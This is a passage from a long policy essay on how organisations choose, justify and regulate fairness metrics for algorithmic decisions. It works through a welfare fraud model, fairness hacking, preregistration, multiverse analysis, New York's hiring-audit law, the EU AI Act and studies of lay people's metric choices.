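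The office should then compare the tolerance with the margin of error. For the original model, the gap of 3.5 points has a 95% interval from about 2.9 to 4.1, calculated as

gap ± 1.96 × √(FPR_A(1 − FPR_A)/9,000 + FPR_B(1 − FPR_B)/9,500).

The whole interval lies above the 1-point limit, so the model fails. With the stricter threshold, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model passes. If an interval crossed the limit, the entry should be "undecided", because otherwise an office could pass any test by collecting too little data.

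Missing outcomes also add much more error to some metrics than to others. If investigators randomly audited 1,000 of the claims in A that the original model didn't flag, they would expect to find about 45 frauds. Allowing for chance, the total number of missed frauds could be anywhere from about 290 to 510. The true positive rate could then be between 54% and 68%, but the false positive rate would stay between 6.6% and 6.8%. This narrower range gives the office a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to rely on false positive rates.

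A model can also cross the limit after a change that nobody regards as a decision about fairness. Zhang and Chu ran the same language model on the same records in different technical configurations, using employment status as a test case. In the reference configuration, the model's selection rates for men and women differed by 5.67 points, which exceeded their tolerance of 5. In another configuration, which stores and multiplies numbers less precisely, the gap was 4.17 points and the model passed.

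The less precise version wasn't clearly fairer. It selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and when Zhang and Chu made it select 45% again, it failed this measure again. Smaller changes in arithmetic didn't alter any results in their main tests. Whenever a new configuration changed a pass to a fail, or a fail to a pass, the limit was within the margin of error. A software update is therefore a good reason to repeat the test, but a narrow pass was already weak evidence before the update.

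Recording who decided gives critics someone to question and shows whether a manager chose the metric or a programmer kept the default. Recording the head of investigations' objection helps a later review, because she may have foreseen what will go wrong. If fraud in A rises after the change, the office will already know what she expected and why.

### Accepting or refusing the trade-off

The same figures can support opposite decisions. An office that adopts the stricter threshold might write:

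"An honest person in group A should run no greater risk of losing several weeks' payments than an honest person in group B. The stricter threshold achieves this and spares 316 honest people a year. We accept that 150 more frauds will go undetected, because we can sometimes recover stolen money but can't undo an eviction. Past investigations concentrated on A, so our estimates may also exaggerate the risk there. We recognise that some claimants in B will face a check when claimants in A with the same estimated risk will not."

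An office that refuses might write:

"We use one threshold for everyone. Under separate thresholds, we would check one person but not another with the same estimated risk because they belong to different groups. The stricter threshold would remove 466 flags, of which 150, or 32%, are correct. That is above the 25% at which we think a check is worthwhile. Honest people in A will continue to face about twice as many checks as those in B. If checks turn out to be more harmful than we thought, we will raise the threshold for both groups."

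The second office could cite *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. The office could also mention the legal risk of using separate thresholds for ethnic groups.

The financial difference between the two offices' choices is smaller than it may seem. At the earlier illustrative values of £100 for a check and £400 for catching a fraud, removing the 466 flags saves £46,600 in checks but loses £60,000 from frauds no longer caught. The net loss is £13,400, or about £42 for each honest person spared a check. The stricter threshold is worth that loss to anyone who thinks a needless check does about £42 more harm than the office assumed.

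However, the same extra harm would apply to honest people in B, so it would raise the best threshold from 25% to about 32% for everyone. The first office used a different threshold for A alone, and to defend that it has to rely on its premise about equal risk or on its suspicion that the estimates for A are too high.

A second team of investigators could settle the suspicion by re-examining a sample of confirmed frauds without knowing the claimants' groups. If they overturned a much larger share of the findings in A than in B, the case for refusing would weaken considerably. If the shares were about the same, the first office would have to rest its case on the moral premise, which its critics could address directly.

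### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Either justification is less convincing if the office wrote it after seeing the results. An office could compute several metrics, notice that the original model satisfied predictive parity, and then declare that a flag should mean the same for everyone. It would produce the same document as an office that had believed this from the start.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023) named fairness hacking after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A developer can report only favourable metrics, which Putman and colleagues call fairness washing, or keep one metric and search for groups that give the desired result. Fairness hacking can also be used to make a fair model look biased.

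Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated both methods on an American survey of medical spending, with a model that predicts how much care people use. On race, four of 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, but a developer who reported only one metric could have reported bias against either group.

The survey also allowed comparisons on 134 yes-or-no characteristics. At the usual 5% significance level, about seven of these would appear to show bias even if there were none. The simplest correction divides 5% by 134, so that each comparison requires stronger evidence. After this correction, the 8.4-point racial gap in selection rates was still statistically significant, but the larger 12.1-point gap in true positive rates no longer was.

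A company could also abuse the correction for multiple comparisons to hide a racial gap. Adding a hundred irrelevant characteristics to its test would widen the margin of error until the gap was no longer statistically significant. The correction works only if the company had a good reason to make the comparisons, so it should list the groups in advance.

No statistical correction can account for a search among metrics, because predictive parity and demographic parity measure different things and both can be correct. Meding and Hagendorff therefore want developers to justify the metric they choose. They worry that publishing every metric would produce a mass of contradictions, but accept that it can expose hidden moral assumptions if developers explain why they dismissed some results. The office takes this second approach in the fraud record, committing to one metric and listing the results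 it decided not to act on.

### A dated record made before testing

One safeguard, which scientists call preregistration, is to write most of the record before anyone knows the results. The office would describe the decision, the outcome and the groups, then choose its metric and premise. It would set a tolerance and state how much missed fraud it was willing to accept. It would give a dated copy to someone who can't alter it, such as an auditor or a public registry. After testing, it would add the results and log any change of plan with the date and the reason.

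Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, published the hypotheses, metrics and data exclusion rules for a planned test of how language models treat people from different regions and religious communities in Iraq. They did so before running any model, and promised to log every later change publicly. They know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that fixed its hypotheses and its corrections for multiple comparisons in advance.

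Their plan also states the smallest effect that each test could reliably detect, so anyone who later reads "no evidence of bias" will know how large a bias the test could have missed. One test checks whether a model refuses a request about one group but answers the same request about another. With 50 pairs of requests, they expect about 15 pairs in which the model answers only one. The test would then reliably detect a bias only if about 84% of those refusals involved the same group. With the 30 pairs in an earlier plan, the threshold would have been about 91%.

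The welfare office could do a similar calculation for its group of 800 claimants, of whom about 40 commit fraud. If the model catches 60% of fraud in a much larger comparison group, the office could reliably detect a difference in catch rates only if it were about 22 percentage points or more. The office would do better to calculate this before promising to test for a 5-point gap.

Early review can also find other faults. Before freezing their questions, Alseelawi and Aljumaily had a draft set of 58 questions checked against a list of requirements. Of the 25 groups of related questions, 24 failed at least one requirement. Some prompts gave away what the test was meant to detect, and others became ungrammatical in Arabic when the name of the group changed. The researchers haven't yet tested any models, so their project is an example of careful planning but can't show whether registration makes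 results more trustworthy.

A dated plan does not prove that the developer chose the metric without knowing how the model would score. A developer could run the tests privately and register the plan afterwards, though an auditor could make this harder by holding back test data until the developer registers a plan. Even an honest developer can often predict from the base rates which metrics a model will fail, so readers still have to judge the reasons for the choice themselves.

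Registration shouldn't stop the office from following up on unexpected findings. If testing showed that the model often flagged elderly people who apply on paper, the office should not ignore this just because nobody had listed age in advance. It could investigate, report the finding as unplanned, and include age in the next dated record.

### Rerunning the evaluation under many choices

Even with a metric fixed in advance, an evaluator must still make many smaller choices, such as whether to merge small groups or which year's data to use. A multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed, repeats the analysis under every reasonable combination of these choices and reports the whole range of results. The number of combinations grows quickly. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) calculates that five decisions with four options each produce 1,024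 analyses.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to fairness. They used American census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. They produced 61,440 models by combining the options for nine design decisions, such as how to group ages and which type of model to train. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, which gave 1,720,320 fairness scores.

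The 28 ways came from three choices:

- whether to compare every racial group separately or to compare white people with everyone else
- whether to leave some small groups out of the evaluation
- which of seven sets of people to test on, such as everyone, citizens only or residents of Los Angeles

Every evaluation used the same metric: the gap between groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger. A score of 0 meant no gap, and 1 meant the largest possible gap. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and 0 in another, although the model and its predictions were the same in both.

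These figures probably exaggerate how far reasonable evaluators would disagree. Simson and colleagues included some practices that they strongly discourage, such as excluding small groups, because other researchers use them. Some racial groups were also tiny. Dropping the smallest removed only 0.01% of the training data, and in a group that small, one or two people can push the error rate to 0% or 100%. The metric uses the largest gap between any two groups, so those few people could determine the score. Still, a company that wanted a perfect score could have found an analysis that produced one and described its method truthfully.

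The full analysis takes a lot of computing, but an office with a finished model only needs to evaluate that model in different ways, which takes much less. Simson and colleagues also found that a random 1% of their 61,440 models was enough to identify the most influential design decisions. The most influential was how they divided the data between training and testing, which few people would think of as a decision about fairness.

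For the fraud model, the office might try three definitions of fraud, two ways of counting couples, two time periods and two ways of treating withdrawn claims, which makes 24 evaluations. If the original model's gap in false positive rates stayed between 3 and 4 percentage points in all of them, critics could no longer attribute it to a convenient choice of method. If the gap ranged from 0.5 to 6 points, the office would need to find out which choice caused the variation. If the gap changed a lot between definitions of fraud, for instance, the office should improve its outcome data before arguing further about thresholds.

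An evaluator can also manipulate this method by adding many options that barely affect the result and make it look stable. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends that researchers plan and preregister the analysis where they can, instead of leaving it to critics after publication. The welfare office would then list its 24 evaluations in the dated record, with a reason for each option, and publish all 24 results.

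## Whether the law should fix the metric or require reasons

A legislature that wants openness about fairness metrics could require everyone to report the same metric, or it could let developers choose a metric and require them to explain their choice. If a national law covered every welfare office with a fraud model, the first approach might require each office to publish its false positive rate for each ethnic group, while the second would have each office publish whichever metric it had chosen, with its reasons.

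If the law fixed the metric, anyone could compare the offices on one scale. An office that scored badly couldn't switch to a metric on which it did well, which would stop the simplest kind of fairness hacking. Officials who have to consult the public and answer to elected politicians would also make the value judgement, instead of a programmer who may have kept a toolkit's default.

Supporters of a duty to give reasons reply that no metric suits every decision. A law requiring equal flag rates could have led the fraud office to move 150 needless checks from group A to group B, and the same rule would have harmed minority patients in the cancer drug example. A legislature can't foresee all such cases, but the people who run a system can at least describe their own.

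This objection is weaker if the law fixes a metric for only one kind of decision. New York City has done that for hiring, and its law has been in force long enough for researchers and auditors to study the results.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

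The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women, exactly the four-fifths benchmark. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

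The impact ratio is a form of demographic parity, so it doesn't measure errors. A tool could score a perfect 1 by advancing the qualified men and picking an equal share of the women at random. The city had a practical reason to accept this weakness, because an employer can always count the people it advanced but rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

The median rule for scores is harder to defend. A tool might place 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women above the median, again giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviewed only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them were men, the selection rates would be 16% for men and 4% for women. The audit would not show the resulting ratio of 0.25, which is the one that matters to applicants.

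Auditors may pool data from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool, which can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 60% of men and 30% of women for engineering jobs, and 30% of men and 60% of women for office jobs. If equal numbers of men and women apply for each job, and both jobs have the same number of applicants, the pooled rate is 45% for each sex. The pooled ratio is therefore 1, although the ratio within each job is 0.5. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring this distinction and notes that the official worked example seems to pool all the data. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

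The city's Local Law 144 sets the metric but not how large a gap is acceptable, which is the more contentious part of choosing a metric. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure, though it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

### What employers have published

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for evidence of compliance at 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

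The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because an employer's tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its procedures. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply.

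Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. Their sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse staff, for example.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits below 0.8. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors in those interviews said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have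 stopped using the tool.

Employers may have decided that breaking the publication rule would cost less than publishing evidence that someone might use to sue them. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. If the law fixes the metric, a company can't substitute a more flattering one, but it can still report nothing.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier nine in 386, because it counts audits and the earlier one counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from only 13 distinct reports, about 30 each on average, so low ratios would have been a small share of the total even if most reports had contained one. The later collection also includes more employers and some vendors.

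Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

### Missing applicants and differing calculations

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some of them. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it. For a group with a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x unidentified applicants, the true rate lies between

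s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

If the earlier example had 20 more applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, depending on how many of the 20 were selected. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1. In the audits that disclosed the number of unidentified applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

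Auditors also disagreed about the formula itself. An impact ratio can't be higher than 1 as the city defines it, because the denominator is always the selection rate of the most selected group. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law lets them omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which could cause confusion about whether to compare other groups with them. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants. The ratio for black applicants is above the four-fifths benchmark (0.84) if the auditor compares them with white applicants, but below it (0.70) if the auditor compares them with the small group.

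Other practices made the figures almost meaningless. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little data from actual use, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results could not show how the tool treats anyone. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

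To make results comparable, a law would therefore have to specify the comparison group, how to treat missing data, how to pool jobs and the cutoff, as well as the formula. Choices like these produced very different fairness scores in the multiverse analysis by Simson and colleagues. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard, machine-readable format and a central public collection of audits. The city had no such collection, and they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites for audits.

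### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

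Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city took its 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore checked companies that had already published something, while those that had published nothing faced little risk unless somebody complained. The DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations proactively or to investigate why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

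Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division. It advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

Most of these failures concern who has to report and who checks, so they are only weak evidence against fixing a metric. A duty to give reasons would have the same problems and might be even harder to enforce, because an agency that missed 16 of 17 potential problems in audit documents would probably struggle to judge whether a page of moral argument was adequate. The stronger evidence against the city's approach is that, even with better enforcement, the ratio can look perfect when the employer's actual decisions are very unequal, as in the examples of the median and the pooled jobs.

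### The European Union's documentation duty

The European Union's AI Act relies on explanation instead of a prescribed metric. Before a developer sells or uses a high-risk system, which includes most tools for screening job applicants, it must prepare technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, and four of its entries are relevant to a fairness metric:

- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements
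- the metrics used to measure accuracy and other properties, including "potentially discriminatory impacts"
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used
- "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system"

Together these entries come close to requiring a justification, but none explicitly covers why the developer chose one fairness metric over another. A developer could satisfy the second entry by just naming demographic parity, and the last by defending its measure of overall accuracy. It will have to give a rationale for its fairness metric only if regulators treat that metric as a key design choice. A conflict between two fairness metrics may not count as a trade-off in meeting the Act's requirements, since the Act doesn't require either metric.

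Barr and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, and that some of its provisions on the subject don't use either word. They think this leaves development teams responsible for meeting an unspecific technical requirement, though they consider it normal for a general law to leave the details to technical standards.

Few people will be able to read the documentation. The developer has to keep it for ten years and show it to national authorities on demand. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request it when their work requires it. Customers receive only instructions for use, which must include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. The public gets a short entry in an EU database. A rejected applicant in Paris therefore has no general right to read the reasons for choosing a metric. One in New York may be able to find an impact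 ratio, but not the reasons for using it.

Developers who fear that a published explanation would be used against them in court may write more candidly in a confidential one to a regulator. But nobody outside the authority could then criticise a weak argument, so the benefit would depend entirely on officials having the time and skill to do so.

The duties for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the new date for all systems in areas such as employment and public benefits. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed the duties to 2 August 2028. Developers therefore have at least another year before they must produce the documentation, and nobody can yet judge what they will write.

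### Health care rules and technical standards

There have been two earlier attempts in health care to make developers explain themselves. The first is an American rule, known as HTI-1, on certified software for health records. Since the start of 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool with such software have had to tell users how they tried to make its output fair and how it performed on fairness in testing, along with other information about the tool. The rule doesn't name a metric. The information goes to the hospital that uses the tool, which is closer to the decision than a regulator is. However, in December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove these requirements.

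The second is TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for research papers on clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe any methods they used to address fairness and explain why they used them. They also list and justify all their performance measures, and report results for important subgroups. Of these rules, this one comes closest to a direct request for reasons, though researchers who made no attempt to address fairness could satisfy the fairness item in a few words. The guideline has no legal force and depends on journals to enforce it.

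Standards bodies have tried to supply the detail that laws leave out. IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from a professional association of engineers, calls for organisations to keep a "bias profile", a record of their decisions about bias over the life of a system. The reasons for choosing a metric would fit in this record, but adopting the standard is voluntary. At the European Commission's request, European standards bodies have been preparing standards to support the AI Act, including one on managing bias.

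An existing international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, shows how much guidance standards are likely to give. Barr and colleagues praise its guidance on bias and recommend it to developers, but explain that documents of this kind can't fully cover such a broad subject and often refer readers to the scientific literature. A team looking for a metric may therefore go from the Act to a standard, and then to the research papers whose conflicting metrics made the choice difficult.

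### Fairness reports modelled on sustainability reports

Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, propose that companies report on fairness much as they already report on their environmental and social effects. Sustainability rules typically require a company to explain which issues it considers important and how it selected them. Similarly, Yap and Lim would have a company disclose its main fairness metric, why it adopted that metric and not others, and how it handled the trade-offs.

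Yap and Lim give the example of a system that detects diabetes early. A missed case can lead to years of expensive illness, while a false alarm leads to another test or healthier meals. The company could therefore justify calibrating its scores and equalizing a low false negative rate across groups, and explain that it gave up equal false positive rates because false positives do less harm. This explanation would meet most of the requirements for a complete record of a metric choice, although Yap and Lim don't ask for a tolerance.

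Companies would also report the techniques they used to reduce bias. Yap and Lim include these because a technique can improve a score without removing the problem. Researchers reported large improvements after trying to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Later work showed that the stereotypes could still be recovered from the distances between words. A company can describe such a technique without revealing much about its model, so Yap and Lim reject trade secrecy as an excuse for leaving it out.

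The remaining parts are a list of all the machine learning models a company uses, and access to its datasets for the public or an independent auditor. The list would include models that make no decisions about individuals, because these can also be unfair. In Boston, a smartphone app that detected potholes found more of them in wealthy areas, where more people had smartphones, which could have led the city to direct repairs there.

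The proposal would work on a "comply or explain" basis, which is common in corporate governance. A company either follows the rules or explains why it hasn't, and investors and others decide whether the explanation is good enough. Yap and Lim argue that an existing duty under European data protection law is too weak to serve this purpose. It requires organisations to assess the risks of high-risk data processing, including the risk of discrimination. But the official guidance doesn't mention fairness metrics, and organisations don't have to publish the assessments.

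The model's weakness is its reliance on shareholders, who may care about fairness because a scandal can reduce a company's value. That gives them a reason to want a low risk of scandal, but not necessarily a metric that suits the people affected. A welfare office has no shareholders. Yap and Lim also expect claimants, customers and campaigners to use the reports, and they suggest financial rewards for employees who reveal that their company deliberately left something out. Without such a check, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had really considered the metrics it claims to have rejected.

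"Comply or explain" could also combine the two approaches in a way that Yap and Lim don't propose. For each type of decision, a regulator could name a default metric, and a developer could use another if it published its reasons. For example, every welfare office might have to report false positive rates, but an office that preferred a single risk threshold could publish its argument alongside them. Readers could still compare offices on the same metric, and no developer would have to build a model around a metric that didn't suit the case. The regulator could also require the four counts for each group (true and false positives and negatives), from which anyone could calculate all the metrics in the fraud example. This would work less well for hiring, because employers don't know how rejected applicants would have performed.

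### Whether a duty would produce reasons or boilerplate

Evidence from New York suggests that companies supply what a form requires and little more. Employers had to publish rates and ratios, and Wright and colleagues found that they usually did so with minimal explanation. None of the 13 distinct audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. The students often found the audits and notices buried among privacy statements and diversity reports, some with vague mission statements attached. In a long disclaimer added to its audit, one employer argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

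Some companies also claimed far more than their figures supported. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor who wrote that an audit had ensured its features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. They also describe an auditor that marked tools as "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit by that firm that recorded a failure. If companies make unsupported claims about a ratio, which readers can at least partly check, they could easily make them in a paragraph about values too.

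But the New York results can't show how a duty to give reasons would work, because the city never imposed one. Voluntary disclosure is a poor guide too. The stock phrases on Hugging Face model cards and Amsterdam's list of precautions both came from templates with broad headings and no penalty for a vague answer.

The Delft experiment with toolkits also gives some reason for optimism, because participants began to think about their choice of metric once an interviewer asked about specific uses. This suggests that the wording of a duty could matter a great deal. A company that has to "describe its approach to fairness" can reuse the same paragraph for every product. If it instead had to name a metric it rejected, and the group that would have done better under that metric, it would have to look at its own results first. It could still invent a reason afterwards, but the reason would at least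 concern the system in question, and a critic could test it.

### Studies that could settle the question

A regulator could test whether asking for specific reasons leads companies to explain their fairness metrics better. It could randomly assign companies to three versions of a reporting form. The first would have space only for the results, the second would add a general request to explain the metric, and the third would ask which alternative the company rejected, who would have done better under it, and what evidence supported the choice. Reviewers who didn't know the purpose of the experiment would score the answers.

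The reviewers would need a way to recognise boilerplate. They could remove the company and product names from each explanation and ask readers to match it to the right system from a short list. If readers can't tell whether an explanation is about a fraud model or a hiring tool, it doesn't justify a metric for either. Where the regulator has the power to obtain the company's internal records, the reviewers should also compare each explanation with them to check whether the company had those reasons before it filled in the form.

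If about 15% of companies gave reasons to begin with, as in the articles that Putman and colleagues reviewed, the experiment would need about 120 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. New York couldn't provide that many, since Gerchick and colleagues found only 31 organisations that had posted audits. The European Union could provide enough after December 2027, but the documentation is confidential, so the authorities would have to run the study themselves or give researchers access.

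Researchers could run a quicker test with medical journals. Rountree and colleagues found no fairness metrics in the papers they reviewed, but their count predates TRIPOD+AI. Researchers could repeat it with newer papers and compare journals that require the guideline with those that don't. They would need to record whether each paper gives a reason for its choice of metric that is specific to its patients, because a completed checklist could otherwise be mistaken for an explanation.

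Both studies should measure more than the quality of the written explanations, because a duty to give reasons might also lead some developers to change their metric or abandon a model they couldn't defend. A count of good explanations would miss those developers, so before giving each team the form, researchers would have to record which metric it planned to use.

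## Whether affected people should take part in the choice

Legislators choose the metric if the law fixes it, and developers choose it if the law only requires them to give reasons. Neither kind of law gives a say to the claimants who may lose several weeks' payments. Even if the welfare office published a complete record of why it adopted the stricter threshold for group A and answered every question about it, an honest claimant in group B could still object that nobody had consulted her about the choice.

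### Two views of who should choose

On one view, her objection alone makes the choice illegitimate, however good the office's reasons are. Which innocent people should run the greater risk of a check is a moral question, and data scientists have no special authority on it. The office's staff won't be harmed by the errors, and they may not know how quickly a suspended payment turns into rent arrears. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, argue that the people affected should decide "on equal footing with AI experts" whom to protect, how, and how much unfairness to tolerate. Current practice is far from this, since none of the 312 articles that Putman and colleagues reviewed involved the people an algorithm is applied to. Defenders of value-based transparency add that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they have had a hearing.

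The opposing view is that experts or elected bodies should decide and publish their reasons. Taxpayers are affected as well as claimants, because they bear the cost of missed fraud. A panel of claimants has no mandate from taxpayers, and nobody can vote it out. Its members may also favour whatever protects them. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to rate a system as fairer when it decided in their favour. In the fraud example, honest people in A gain from the stricter threshold but honest people in B do not, so the result of a vote could depend on who took part.

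Dutch public bodies often rely on experts or their own staff for decisions about fairness. In *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), the Rathenau Instituut told the Dutch parliament that agencies have to work out for themselves how to interpret legal rules and turn them into code. The national benefits agency asked an expert committee, the Adviescommissie Analytics, how to decide what is fair and which metrics to use. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, a council that advises the city on algorithms, consists of academics. A data team in Amsterdam used a decision tree to choose the main metric for one model, according to the city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam. The team reasoned that investigations burden citizens and should happen only when necessary.

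People on both sides could accept nearly every entry in a record of a metric choice, but they disagree about its purpose. If the record is meant to inform people, the office has done its duty once claimants can understand its reasons, and those who disagree can complain, sue or vote. If it is meant to let people change the decision, publishing it afterwards is too late. The office would have to circulate a draft while it could still choose another metric, and reply to objections. If every claimant read the record and disagreed with it, the office could carry on until the next election under the first view, but would have to reconsider under the second.

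### What people without AI expertise chose

To find out how lay people would do this job, Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people with no training in building AI. Most were in their twenties, and all but one had a degree. Each spent about 110 minutes with a researcher and a prototype tool that showed a model's predictions of whether 200 loan applicants were good credit risks.

Participants first picked the features, such as age or gender, that they didn't want the model to discriminate on, and ranked them. They then paired each feature with one of eight metrics or one of their own design, set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept, and could finally change their ranking. Luo and colleagues excluded four participants from the analysis because those four cared about which information the model should use to judge whether someone could repay, not about how its results differed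 between groups. The other 26 produced 128 feature-metric pairs.

| Metric | What it asks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Would the result stay the same if only this feature changed? | 31 |
| Custom metric | Mostly combinations of other metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Do creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of approval? | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Are approval rates equal among people who are alike in other relevant ways? | 18 |
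| Consistency | Do similar people get similar results? | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Are approval rates equal among the creditworthy, and among the rest? | 10 |
| Predictive parity or equal false positive rates | Are approvals equally reliable, or equally common among people who aren't creditworthy? | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Are overall approval rates equal? | 0 |

Only six of the 26 people applied one metric, or one combination, to every feature they had selected. Eight used two metrics, ten used three and two used four. Their reasons depended on the feature. Eight people chose counterfactual fairness to remove the influence of features they considered irrelevant, such as age or having a telephone. Five chose equalized odds for foreign workers because it covers both people who would repay and people who wouldn't. For applicants with dependents, three preferred to compare people in similar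 circumstances, and one reasoned that a bank would also need to look at such an applicant's salary or savings.

Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is popular with researchers. Few people chose equal false positive rates, but that result doesn't apply to the fraud example, because a false positive in this study was a loan approved for someone who wasn't creditworthy. In a fraud model, a false positive is an honest claimant flagged as fraudulent. Equal false positive rates would therefore protect honest claimants, much as equal opportunity protected creditworthy applicants in the study.

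The participants set strict limits. On average, they would accept a deviation of 3.2% for equalized odds among foreign workers and 6% for counterfactual fairness by age, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. But the tool did not show how much a stricter limit would reduce accuracy or how many more loans would be refused. The 200 applicants were also too few to verify such limits. Even with two groups of 100, an approval rate of 80% in each group has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

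The sample was small and well educated, and the participants had no loan at stake. Still, they explained why a metric suited a particular feature, which most authors in the survey by Putman and colleagues did not do. Much like the practitioners in the Delft experiment, they had a researcher beside them asking why.

### What Kiva's staff thought parity would miss

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes a different project, which began with what fairness should cover and then turned to how to measure it. The researchers held three workshops with nine employees from five departments of Kiva, an American nonprofit through which people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's recommendations influence which borrowers a lender sees, and the employees discussed how to make search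 results and personalised emails fair.

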